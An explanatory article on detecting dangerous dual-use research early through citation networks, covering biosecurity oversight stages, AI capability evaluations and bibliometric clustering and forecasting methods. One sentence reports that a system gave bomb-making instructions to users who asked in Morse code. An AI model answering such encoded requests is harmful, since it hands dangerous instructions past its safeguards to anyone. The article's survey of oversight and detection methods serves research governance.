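# Citation-based early warning of dual-use and dangerous research

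## What is dual-use research, and when can anyone still intervene?

Citation-based early warning means using publication records to notice a dangerous line of research while someone can still intervene. Each scientific paper lists the earlier papers it builds on. Those lists link millions of papers into a network, which computer programs can search for new research topics as they form. Most new topics are harmless and many are valuable, but a few could give people the means to do serious harm, such as by making a virus spread more easily or by automating attacks on computer systems. Whether people could use the network to find those few in time depends on what counts as dangerous research and on who can stop or change a project at each stage.

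### Four overlapping terms

In its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) describes *dual-use research* as work done for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose results someone could deliberately misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. For example, brain research can lead to treatments for Parkinson's disease, but the same knowledge might help someone manipulate how other people think, move or behave. A great deal of biology is dual-use by this definition, so the term is too broad to trigger a warning.

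*Dual-use research of concern*, or DURC, is the narrower class of life-science research that official policies single out for extra review. WHO includes research that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. A standard example, listed by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, is the synthesis of poliovirus, which American researchers built from artificial DNA in 2002. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) quotes a slightly different test used by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is whether one can reasonably anticipate a directly harmful use "based on current understanding". That understanding can change after a paper is published, while the paper remains available. Smith and Sandbrink note that the published genome of the 1918 influenza virus has become riskier as more people gain the ability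 to synthesise viruses. In 2022 the American DURC policies covered only 15 listed agents and toxins at federally funded institutions. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced lists with a general description of dangerous outcomes.

*Gain-of-function research* has a broad sense and a narrow one, and people in the debate often switch between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes the broad sense as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often happen in nature. The narrow sense, which US policy adopted, covers only work on pathogens (disease-causing organisms) that could start a pandemic. The usual example is a set of NIH-funded studies, made public in 2011, of how the bird flu virus H5N1 might come to spread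 between mammals. Defenders of such work say it shows which natural mutations to watch for and helps vaccine makers prepare. Critics answer that an accident or a theft could cause the kind of pandemic the work is meant to prevent, and that researchers would learn as much from safer methods.

Even the narrow sense is open to dispute. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some of this research. Critics later argued that the pause should have covered an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Others replied that the study had not made the virus more transmissible, since the unmodified virus could already infect human cells. NIH reportedly took the second view. Both sides could read the full published paper and still disagreed, so software that reads abstracts is unlikely to settle such a question.

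*Dangerous capability research* in artificial intelligence examines whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it by acting on its own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argued early on that developers must be able to identify such capabilities, and gave cyberattacks and manipulation as examples. In a recent case, researchers at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the attacks did not affect any system then in use. Cryptographers can use these results to learn which designs to avoid, but the results also show other readers that a model can find such attacks.

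This kind of research can therefore be dual-use itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing a system for dangerous capabilities, where developers have some shared interest in exchanging methods, from drawing out more of those capabilities, where the methods may be too sensitive to share. Most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a paper that reports no dangerous capability is weaker evidence than a paper that reports one.

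### Why research leaves a trail

A paper is a written account of the question, methods and results of a piece of research. Traditionally, a journal publishes it after peer review, in which other specialists check the manuscript. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before peer review. Nearly every paper and preprint ends with a reference list, and each entry in that list is a citation, a link from the newer work to an older one. A paper has a complete reference list on the day it appears, but it gains citations only later, as other people publish work that cites it.

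The trail is public, dated and hard to erase. A preprint on medRxiv, a server for medical research, receives a permanent identifier called a DOI, and outside services such as Crossref and Google Scholar index it, so a trace remains whatever the server does later. Software can also read the trail. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), a team of four, used a program to screen 52,713 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv by title and abstract only. The program used word lists and a language model, not citations. A flag meant that a text resembled an official category of concern, but did not show that the research was dangerous.

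### From idea to use

At the start, a project is **an idea** shared by a few people, and they can drop or redesign it without burdening anyone else, as researchers sometimes do. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists studying nuclear fission stopped publishing for fear of helping Germany build a bomb. Petro writes in *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* that later government controls on nuclear research worked fairly well because the field was young and only a handful of people had the expertise. The life sciences have tens of thousands of researchers in many countries, and many of them may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). Smith and Sandbrink see preregistration as a chance to intervene, because researchers file a study plan before starting work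 and the platform that receives it could ask about misuse.

An outsider first sees the plan in **the grant application**. Funders can ask applicants about misuse, tell reviewers to consider it, and make funding conditional on a safer design. The US government can also classify the results. Under a 1985 directive that Petro describes, an agency must decide whether to do so before it awards the grant, and it may not otherwise restrict the reporting of fundamental research it funds, except where a statute provides for it. A refusal at this stage comes before any dangerous results exist, but a rejected applicant may find another sponsor. The Congressional Research Service also cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, which some of the oversight rules do not cover.

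During **the experiment**, it is mainly the institution and the funder that can intervene. The institution can act through its review committee and safety officers, and the funder can suspend payment. After the 2014 pause, one NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions to identify projects that it thought the pause covered. Some research cannot be recognized as dangerous before this stage. Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus more virulent when they modified it, so a reviewer who judged the proposal by its aim could have approved it in good faith. Once there is a result, no committee can remove it from the memory of the people in the laboratory. The experiment may also have produced an organism that could escape. Smith and Sandbrink report that incidents in three laboratories infected six people with the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004. A monitor that reads publications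 cannot prevent such an accident in a project that has not yet published anything.

**The preprint** comes next in much of biology, and posting it is the sharpest boundary in the sequence. On bioRxiv, staff check each submission, and then volunteer scientists consider, among other things, whether posting it could harm the public. This usually takes 24 to 48 hours, and about 5% of submissions fail to meet the server's criteria for any reason, according to bioRxiv (2022). Screening on medRxiv takes two to four days and explicitly covers dual-use research of concern. Other servers had looser rules. Smith and Sandbrink found in 2022 that arXiv, which also accepts quantitative biology, did not mention security or dual use in its description of moderation. They also knew of a paper that appeared on arXiv after bioRxiv had declined it over public health concerns. Authors can withdraw a preprint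 after it is posted on medRxiv, but the server keeps the original accessible under a watermark. It has removed papers only in extremely rare cases, for legal or safety reasons, and removal would not recall copies that readers had already made.

An editor who handles **the journal article** can reject it or ask the authors to leave something out. In 2014, after editors, authors and branches of the US government had conferred, two papers on a new botulinum toxin appeared without the gene sequences. Withholding the sequences could work because they were not yet public. Preprints often remove this option. Inglis (2022), speaking for bioRxiv and medRxiv, says that over 70% of bioRxiv preprints reach a journal within two years, and anyone can already download those papers when the editor reviews them. At WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* meeting in September 2025, publishers and editors discussed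 such alternative routes as a weakness in their own checks. They also have no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of a dual-use manuscript.

The next stage is **follow-up by others**, who read, cite, repeat and extend the work. Nobody can retract the idea by now, but each follow-up project begins with its own plan and often its own grant application, so funders and institutions have another chance to intervene each time. Authors can also still place sensitive data, code or protocols in repositories that check who is requesting them. Broad restrictions at this stage do harm. Petro compares the life sciences to a spider's web, because restricting one field weakens others that seem unrelated, including the vaccine research that a defender would need.

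The last stage is **use**, where the checkpoints are physical. In 2009 several leading companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their customers and the sequences they request. Police and intelligence services can look for people who mean harm, and health agencies can stock treatments. After an attack or outbreak, all anyone can do is respond.

In most countries, formal rules cover few of these checkpoints. Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with a formal framework for DURC oversight. Smith and Sandbrink cite a stricter measure, the Global Health Security Index, by which only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research on especially dangerous pathogens.

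An AI project can skip several of the steps. A company that pays for its own research submits no grant application, and the decisive moment is the model's release, which may come before any paper or without one. Outside evaluators can test a model before release, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Some failures are discovered only after release, as when researchers found that one system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict access at that point, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, IISD's summary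 of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that this makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

### Finding, judging and alerting

A warning system has to do three separate jobs. First, it has to find a new topic by looking for papers that cite the same sources or a group of papers that grows unusually fast. Second, it has to judge whether the topic is dangerous. Citation patterns help little with this, since a promising vaccine and a method for defeating vaccines could produce similar growth. Third, it has to send an alert, a notice that names a paper or topic for human review, to someone who has the authority to act and still has time to do so.

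A system that does one of these jobs well may still do the others badly. Sharma and colleagues compare their own screening to a smoke alarm, which cannot put out a fire. Losses at each stage also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a system finds four in five dangerous topics, that reviewers recognise four in five of those, and that four in five of the resulting alerts reach the right person in time. The system then catches about half of the dangerous topics (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

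### Lead time

Lead time is the time between an alert and the last moment at which a given intervention would still work. If the alert arrives on date *A* and the intervention stops being useful after date *T*, the lead time is *T* − *A*, and a negative number means the alert came too late. An alert has a separate lead time for each intervention. In an invented example, a virology preprint goes online on 1 March 2029, and a monitor issues an alert on 1 June, after the first few papers have cited it. The alert comes three months too late to stop the preprint's release, but it may still have a positive lead time for other interventions.

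| Intervention | Last useful date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or redesign the original grant | 1 January 2027 | −29 months |
| Stop the experiment before it yields a result | 1 June 2028 | −12 months |
| Keep the preprint offline | 1 March 2029 | −3 months |
| Attach conditions to another group's follow-up grant | 1 December 2029 | +6 months |
| Update the screening of DNA orders before anyone attempts misuse | Unknown | Unknown |

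A positive lead time may still be too short. Six months is enough if the funder's committee needs four months to convene experts and reach a decision, but not if it needs eight.

How early a warning must come depends on the stage. A warning about the original grant must come before the project has published anything, so it would have to be a forecast based on older papers on neighbouring subjects. A warning to the preprint server must come within the two to four days of screening. For follow-up grants, a delay of some months may do no harm. For defences against misuse, a delay of years may or may not be tolerable, because the deadline depends on when someone plans to misuse the research, which they will not announce.

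A monitor that depends on citations from later papers will nearly always flag a paper too late to prevent the work it reports. It can still give early warning about the research direction if the dangerous capability needs several more projects and the monitor flags the enabling paper, the first one that makes the capability practicable, before those projects are funded. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that intervening at the design stage may work better than suppressing results once the work is done. They also concede that the most worrying biology tends to be exploratory, with aims and methods that nobody can fully specify in advance, so reviewers have the least information at the stage when funders could prevent the most harm.

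## How does a computer find a new research topic in the literature?

A program can look for new topics using three kinds of evidence: which papers cite which, what words they contain, and how many appear each year. None of this requires subject knowledge, such as what a virus or an encryption algorithm is, so one method can search all of science at once. For the same reason, the program only produces groups of papers, and people have to work out what each group is about.

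### Three ways to link two papers

Take three older papers, A, B and C, and three new ones, P, Q and R, that appear on the same day. P and Q both cite A and B. R cites B and C.

A *direct citation* links a paper to a work in its reference list. *Bibliographic coupling* links two papers that cite the same earlier work, and the link strengthens with each reference they share. *Co-citation* links two papers that later papers cite together, and its strength is the number of papers that cite both.

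| Type of link | Links in the example | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | P–A, P–B, Q–A, Q–B, R–B, R–C | 6 |
| Bibliographic coupling | P–Q (2), P–R (1), Q–R (1) | 4 |
| Co-citation | A–B (2), B–C (1) | 3 |

*A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (Waltman, Boyack and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for coupling strength and co-citation strength. Let c(i, k) equal 1 if paper i cites paper k, and 0 otherwise. The coupling strength of papers i and j is the sum of c(i, k) × c(j, k) over every paper k in the database. P and Q both cite A and B but do not both cite C, so their coupling strength is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The co-citation strength of i and j is the sum of c(k, i) × c(k, j), which is the number of papers that cite both.

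All the coupling links between P, Q and R exist on the day of publication. The co-citation links in the table join only the older papers, because nobody has yet had time to cite the new ones. If a paper S appears fourteen months later and cites both P and Q, they gain their first co-citation link that day. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015), a review of how to define and measure emergence, finds that coupling depends less on the passage of time than co-citation does.

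Coupling still needs at least two papers, so the first paper on a new topic can couple only with papers on older topics that share some of its references. An enabling paper may therefore look like another contribution to an established field until more papers on its topic appear.

Researchers disagree about which type of citation link produces the most accurate groups of papers. In *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, Klavans and Boyack (2015) used articles with at least 100 references as their standard, assuming that a good classification would concentrate each article's references in a few groups. Direct citation did this best. Waltman and colleagues instead checked whether papers in the same group had similar titles and abstracts, and found that coupling performed better than both direct citation and co-citation in cell biology, condensed matter physics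 and economics. They argue that a test should use evidence independent of the links being tested, whereas the earlier test used citations to judge citation links.

*Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) notes evidence that direct citation does better over long periods. P, Q and R do not cite each other, so direct citation can connect them only through older papers. Waltman and colleagues tested a version that makes these connections by adding any outside paper directly linked to at least two of the papers under study (here A and B, but not C), and it performed as well as coupling or slightly better. An early warning system has to work with short periods, which favours coupling or this extended method. However, coupling takes much more computation. *Granularity* counts about 600 million direct citations in one large database,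 and estimates that it holds 100 billion couplings and 30 billion co-citations.

### From links to clusters

A research cluster is a set of papers that an algorithm groups together because they are closely linked. The algorithm first gives every pair of papers a weight, such as the number of references they share. It then looks for a way to divide the papers so that pairs with high weights fall in the same group. Waltman and colleagues score a division by taking every pair of papers that share a group, subtracting a fixed number γ (gamma) from the pair's weight, and adding up the results. Each of these pairs therefore raises the score if its weight is above γ and lowers it if its weight is below γ.

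With γ = 1.5, grouping P and Q scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Adding R brings in two pairs of weight 1, each of which lowers the total by 0.5, so the total falls to −0.5 and R should be left out. With γ = 0.5, P and Q score 1.5, and adding R raises the total to 2.5, so all three belong together. Both groupings are valid, and the analyst decides how finely to divide the literature by choosing γ. A low γ may merge 30 papers on a dangerous technique into a field of 3,000, where they are hard to notice, while a very high γ may split them into groups too small to show any growth.

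To find new topics, the analyst repeats the clustering for each year and matches the clusters across years. Under one rule that Rotolo and colleagues describe, a cluster counts as new if less than 30% of its references also appear in the reference lists of earlier clusters. For example, if a 2029 cluster cites 200 works and 50 of them appear in earlier lists, the overlap is 25% and the cluster counts as a new topic. If 70 of them appeared there, the overlap would be 35% and the cluster would count as a continuation.

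This step wrongly identifies many clusters as new. Research changes constantly, so few clusters reappear intact the next year and a large share look new. Analysts therefore add conditions, and some require a cluster to be growing fast and to be new under two different clustering methods. *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (2017) tried to get similar results more simply, using only direct citations between about nine million papers from 2003 to 2012.

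### The Map of Science

The Map of Science is a free online tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to ETO's *Documentation*, it divides more than 287 million publications into nearly 92,000 clusters. Users can filter the clusters by subject, country, growth and other features, and see which ones ETO expects to grow unusually fast. The *Map of Science* front page listed its last update as 15 October 2026.

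The version of ETO's Map of Science that CSET (2023) described had over 85,000 clusters and used only citations. *Big changes to the Map of Science*, from ETO, explains that some of those clusters mixed unrelated subjects because one paper happened to cite another. In December 2025, ETO switched to a network that combines direct citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts. The new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so the increase of 7,000 clusters since 2023 does not mean that science gained that many topics.

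The clustering algorithm is partly random, so two runs can put the same paper in different groups. To reduce this, according to ETO's *Documentation* of the research clusters, the team ran the algorithm five times and dropped any citation link whose two papers landed in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. They then clustered the papers again using the links they had kept, broke up every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, and moved those papers to the nearest remaining cluster. Fewer than 1% of papers now switch clusters from one run to the next.

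More important for early warning, the team sets aside recent papers and those with few links before clustering, then adds them to the finished clusters. A paper helps to form the clusters only if it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others, or is more than 1,000 days old and has at least one reference and one citation. ETO's *Documentation* from July 2026 dates the last full clustering to December 2025, so papers published after about March 2023 did not affect the cluster boundaries. A line of research that began in 2024 therefore has no cluster of its own. The team places its papers in whichever older clusters they link to most strongly, and a user could notice the new research only if one of those clusters grew unusually fast.

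These choices make sense for a reference map, which should be stable, but they make the map a poor alarm. ETO itself warns users not to draw firm conclusions about the last one to two years, because its data sources are slow to add new publications. It also lists these limits:

- The map is a snapshot, and users cannot follow a cluster's history as it splits, merges or changes subject.
- It leaves out unpublished work, including classified research and trade secrets.
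- It leaves out publications that appear only in journals based in China.
- Some clusters have no single clear topic, and a language model writes the titles and summaries, which can contain errors.

ETO's *growth rating* ranks clusters by how fast they grew over the past three years. A cluster with a rating of 90 grew faster than 90% of the others, but its topic may not be new.

### What makes a topic emerging

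Rotolo and colleagues narrowed 2,201 publications on emerging technologies to twelve that contributed a definition, and drew five attributes from them. An emerging technology is radically novel, meaning it does a job by a different basic principle. It grows fast relative to others in its field, and it is coherent, with a recognisable identity that lasts. It may have a prominent impact, and its future is uncertain and ambiguous. Similarly, an emerging topic in the scientific literature is a new, fast-growing and increasingly coherent line of research whose importance is still unclear.

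| Attribute | Evidence available early | Evidence available later |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | Reviews, editorials and news articles that explain what is different | New clusters in maps of several years |
| Relatively fast growth | Possibly grant data | Yearly counts of papers, patents and authors |
| Coherence | Researchers settle on one name or an acronym; conferences add sessions | Dense clusters that persist; new journals |
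| Prominent impact | Only people's expectations | Highly cited papers; new kinds of organisation joining the field |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Competing accounts of what the technology is for | Few good measures |

Much of the early evidence for a new topic comes from reading, and most of the quantitative evidence comes later. Analysts measure growth most often, but Rotolo and colleagues consider it especially hard to measure while a technology is still emerging, because the papers do not exist yet. Novelty is highest at the start, when there is little growth or coherence, and declines as the topic grows. A monitor that requires high levels of all three may reject a topic at first for being too small and later for no longer being new.

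Nine of the twelve definitions mention impact and only three mention growth, yet most of the computer methods measure growth and novelty. Early signs of coherence can also be misleading, because researchers who want funding have a reason to present scattered projects as one field. Rotolo and colleagues give nanotechnology as an example.

New topics do not always grow. Lu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, followed 1,279 terms that the US National Library of Medicine added to its subject index between 2001 and 2010. By the end of 2019, some had become popular and stayed popular, some had faded, some had fluctuated, and some had never become popular. Lu and colleagues also note that a search for fast-growing terms picks up old topics that have revived. These might be worth monitoring for safety too, since an old line of research can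 become dangerous when new tools make it practical.

### Bursts and growth rates

A burst is a period in which a word or topic appears much more often than usual. A simple threshold does not find bursts reliably, because counts vary from year to year and a single quiet year would split a long burst in two. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, solved this with a model that penalizes switching between normal and burst states, which makes a brief dip less likely to split a burst.

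In the two-state version, a topic is in either a normal state or a burst state each year. In the normal state, a word is expected to appear in its long-run average share of that year's titles. In the burst state, the expected share is higher, for example twice the average. The program measures how poorly each state fits each year's count, adds a penalty each time the topic enters a burst, and chooses the sequence of states with the lowest total. With Kleinberg's default setting, the penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of yearly batches of papers.

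Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and a word appears in four titles a year for seven years and then in eight a year for three years. The burst state fits the last three years better by about 1.0 in total, which is less than the penalty of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for entering a burst, so the program reports no burst. If the count had risen to twelve a year, the improvement would have been about 5.8 and the program would have reported a burst.

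Kleinberg tested the method on the titles of papers at two database conferences from 1975 to 2001. The strongest bursts included "mining" from 1995, "web" from 1998 and "xml" from 1999, which all reflected real changes in the field. Other bursts only reflected fashions in wording. "Data" and "base" had bursts in the 1970s because many authors still wrote "database" as two words, and "how" had one at two theory conferences because titles beginning "How to" were popular. The analysis used every title up to 2001, so it could date the "mining" burst to 1995 using evidence from later years. A program running in 1995 might not have detected the burst that year.

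A growth model estimates how fast a topic is growing. The simplest one assumes that the number of new papers per year grows by a constant percentage, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(kt), where N₀ is the yearly count at the start, t is the time in years and k is the continuous growth rate. The count doubles every ln 2 / k years. With k = 0.35, a topic grows by about 42% a year and doubles in roughly two years, so ten papers a year become about 20 after two years and 40 after four. Growth eventually slows because the supply of researchers and money is limited.

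### When a doubling means nothing

If a topic goes from four papers one year to eight the next, the formula gives k = 0.69 and a doubling time of one year, but the change may be due to chance. Suppose the true rate never changed, and each of the twelve papers was equally likely to fall in either year, like twelve tosses of a coin. The chance of eight or more in the second year is 794 / 4,096, or about 19%. Among 10,000 such topics with no real growth, about 1,900 would therefore at least double their paper count.

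The same doubling from 40 to 80 would happen by chance only about once in 6,000 cases. Larger counts also make the growth rate less uncertain. A standard 95% interval for growth from 4 to 8 papers runs from a 40% fall to a more than sixfold rise, while for 40 to 80 it runs from a rise of about 37% to nearly a tripling. These figures understate the uncertainty for small topics, because papers do not arrive independently. One laboratory may publish three papers from a single project, or a journal may devote an issue to the subject.

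Ranking words by how fast their use grows can pick out words that aren't research topics. In an example from the textbook chapter *Detecting Emerging Topics*, which uses a sample of 120 documents, "Covid-19" ranks first, but "number", "top" and the equals sign are also in the top five. The chapter recommends requiring a minimum count and several years of sustained growth. It also recommends measuring a topic's share of all papers instead of its raw total, because adding journals to a database makes every topic appear to grow.

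These precautions delay detection. If a monitor ignores topics below 32 papers a year, a topic that now has eight a year and doubles annually will stay below the threshold for two more years. A dangerous line of research may become workable after only a handful of papers, so the statistically safest rule may detect it too late.

### Using the words instead of the citations

A program can compare the text of papers as soon as they appear, even if they share no references. A *topic model* treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. An abstract might be 60% virology and 40% machine learning. The program uses only the words to infer the topics and mixtures that would best account for them. The most common method is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA). Its topics have no names, so an analyst has to label them from word lists such as "blockchain,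 transaction, bitcoin, currency".

Counting keywords is easier to interpret than topic modeling, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses keyword counts to compare publications across conferences and journals. The paper describes the two methods as complementary, since topic models can find themes that nobody thought to put on the keyword list.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a language model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can treat each paper as a point in space and look for clusters of points. This can group papers on "deep learning" with papers on "neural networks" even if they share few words. Clustering programs often leave isolated points ungrouped, as outliers. Some outliers later turn out to be the first papers on a new topic, according to *Predicting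 Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026), but others join existing topics or stay isolated, and they all look much the same on the day of publication.

*Citations Are Late* (2026) compares signals from titles and abstracts with a citation index that cannot be calculated until five years of later citations are available. This gives the text signals a large head start. Bibliographic coupling would be a harder test, because it is also available on the day of publication.

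### Fourteen million documents, and a topic everyone knew

Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022) combined several of these methods in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*. They collected the titles and abstracts of about 11.5 million publications, 1.4 million patents and 0.9 million grants from 2014 to 2018. They used LDA to sort the text into 10,000 topics, fitted the exponential model to each, and had analysts label the 200 fastest-growing. The average topic grew by 3.5% a year, enough to double in about 20 years.

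The analysts concluded that deep learning for machine vision was the fastest-growing area. The fastest-growing single topic was blockchain, at 106% a year, but the model fitted it poorly and the margin of error was 25 percentage points. The next seven topics were about neural networks, deep learning or images, and grew by 75% to 95% a year. When the analysts merged related topics into broader groups, neural networks came first at 77% and machine vision second at 60%. Their conclusion therefore depends on treating these overlapping topics as one area.

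Deep learning was already well known by 2018, when the data ended. A deep neural network had won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and three pioneers of deep learning received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Finding the topic is still a useful check, because a method that missed the largest boom in computer science would be worthless. But it shows only that the method can recover a trend that experts already know about.

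A warning system would be more useful for small topics that few people are watching. The scan found some, including the medical use of a ratio of two types of white blood cell, and bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic. Javier and colleagues say that bupivacaine may not be an emerging topic, and that an analyst would have to find out why it grew. They present the scan as a way to narrow down what experts should examine. They did not test whether the small topics kept growing after 2018. A harder test would be to run the same program on data up to 2011 and see whether deep learning already stood out from the thousands of other topics.

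## Can a topic be predicted before it grows?

Researchers can test a forecasting program by running it on a database cut off at an earlier year and comparing its forecasts with what scientists later published. Javier and colleagues did not do this for deep learning, but other groups have done it for thousands of topics, and a few report success rates of 80% or 90%. Those rates are hard to compare because each group predicted something different, such as a cluster's growth, a major prize or a drug approval. A program's usefulness for early warning also depends on how much researchers had already published when it gave its signal.

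Tests of forecasts on past data share a flaw called leakage, in which information from after the cut-off date gets into the forecast. For example, a database compiled in 2018 may use citations made after 2010 to sort papers from 2010 into clusters, so the clusters partly reflect which topics later grew.

### Topics that do not have a name yet

Most detection methods need a topic to have a name. Salatino (2018) tried to detect topics that did not yet have one in *Early Detection of Research Trends*, a doctoral thesis at the Open University. The idea was that a new topic develops from established topics, which researchers begin to combine before the new topic exists.

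Salatino built a network of computer science topics for each year from 1995 to 2010. Two topics are linked if papers deal with both, and more such papers make the link stronger. For each topic that was about to appear for the first time, Salatino measured how fast links were strengthening among the 20, 40 or 60 established topics most closely associated with it. These links strengthened markedly faster than the links around a comparison group of existing topics. Salatino's thesis shows the pattern for the semantic web, cloud computing and deep learning.

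The second half of the thesis reverses the procedure with a program called Augur, which starts from the network, finds groups of topics whose links are strengthening quickly, and presents each group as the likely parents of a new topic. Salatino tested Augur on 1,408 topics that debuted between 2000 and 2011. It beat four other ways of grouping the network on both precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that trigger an alert). For example, one group from the 1999 network matched the Resource Description Framework, a standard for describing data on the web, which debuted in 2000.

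Salatino could make that match because the new topic was already known by the time of the test. A user in 1999 would have had only a list of existing topics and would have had to guess what new topic they would produce. One group could also match several new topics, and one new topic could match several groups. If a similar program reported that virology and protein design were converging, a biosecurity reviewer could agree and still not know which project to look at. Salatino's plans for future work include an evaluation by human judges.

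A more recent system, described in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026), makes a narrower forecast, about pairs of concepts. It uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue that tags papers with concepts from a fixed hierarchy. It links two quantum computing concepts in any year when enough papers carry both tags (two papers in the early 1990s, seven by 2023). From 59 features of the resulting network, the model estimates whether a pair will be linked one to five years later and how many papers will combine the two concepts.

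One of the most useful features is the Adamic–Adar index, which measures how much two concepts have in common. For each neighbour they share, it adds 1/ln(k), where k is the number of links that neighbour has. If two concepts share one neighbour with 3 links and another with 20, the index is 0.91 + 0.33 = 1.24. The neighbour with fewer links counts for more because two concepts that share such a neighbour are more likely to become linked themselves.

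Maillart and colleagues report a ROC-AUC between 0.954 and 0.967 for quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a random pair that becomes linked higher than a random pair that does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was fairly clean because they trained the model on earlier years and tested it on 2022 and 2023.

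The score is less impressive than it looks. At longer horizons, the most informative feature is whether the link already exists, so part of the score comes from predicting that existing combinations will continue. Most pairs of concepts never get a link, and ROC-AUC doesn't account for how rare links are, so a model can score 0.96 and still raise many false alarms. Both concepts must also already be in the OpenAlex hierarchy, so the method can't cover a technique too new to have been tagged.

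The tags can be misleading. In one test case, the model forecast a stronger tie between quantum technologies and "generative grammar", which Maillart and colleagues read as a sign that quantum computing and machine learning are converging. But generative grammar is a theory in linguistics, so OpenAlex may have mislabelled papers on generative AI.

They concede that errors in the tagging carry over into the forecasts. They also say that they predict a precursor of breakthroughs, and that nobody has yet checked whether the predicted links lead to influential work more often than other links do.

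### Clusters that are about to grow

In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) ran the largest test of this kind, with more than a million forecasts. They used direct citations to group tens of millions of papers into roughly 100,000 clusters and tried to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally over the next three years.

A cluster's growth rate is (S₂/S₁)^(1/n), where S₁ is its share of all publications in its best year so far, S₂ is its share in the target year, and n is the number of years between them. Growth is exceptional if this rate exceeds 1.08, which means the cluster's share grows by more than 8% a year. Since the whole literature grows by about 2% a year, the number of papers in a cluster at this threshold grows by about 10% a year, or by about a third over three years.

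Their score for each cluster combines four measurements:

- how recently the cluster reached its highest share of publications;
- how new its papers are;
- whether its papers have begun to cite more recent work than they used to;
- how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals.

FUSE, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, borrowed the benchmark from weather forecasting. A good forecaster who predicts major storms three days ahead is right about one time in three and catches about half the storms. FUSE's measure divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The forecaster has about two false alarms and one miss for every hit, which gives a score of 1/4, so the pass mark was 25%.

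The cleanest results come from forecasts made in 2014 with clusters built from papers up to 2012, because later citations could not have influenced them. These forecasts cover only clusters with at least 20 papers a year.

| Field | Clusters that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 172 of 3,261 (5.3%) | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Biochemistry | 98 of 2,685 (3.6%) | 42.1% | 62.2% |
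| Medicine | 113 of 5,466 (2.1%) | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Infectious disease | 21 of 971 (2.2%) | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Politics, law and economics | 155 of 4,473 (3.5%) | 19.7% | 29.7% |

In computing, random picks of clusters would have been right about 5% of the time, so the method was right eight times as often. Six of the nine fields met the benchmark. Infectious disease, which matters a great deal for biosecurity, did not. The forecasts identified 9 of the 21 clusters in that field that grew rapidly. The field did pass in a second set of clusters, but that set used citations from after 2014.

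The test was also a little generous, because Klavans and colleagues set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of clusters that grew, which nobody could have known in 2014. When they included clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year, the overall score fell below 25% in every year they tested. They had excluded these clusters partly because the people who use such forecasts do not care about topics that small, but a biosecurity monitor might care mainly about them.

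The method mostly predicts that existing growth will continue. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those then at their highest share of publications went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 4 of the 13,150 whose share had peaked more than five years earlier. The forecasts in computing were good, but they were about topics that were already taking off. The ten computing clusters with the best scores in 2014 were all at their peak that year, and eight of them kept growing fast, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

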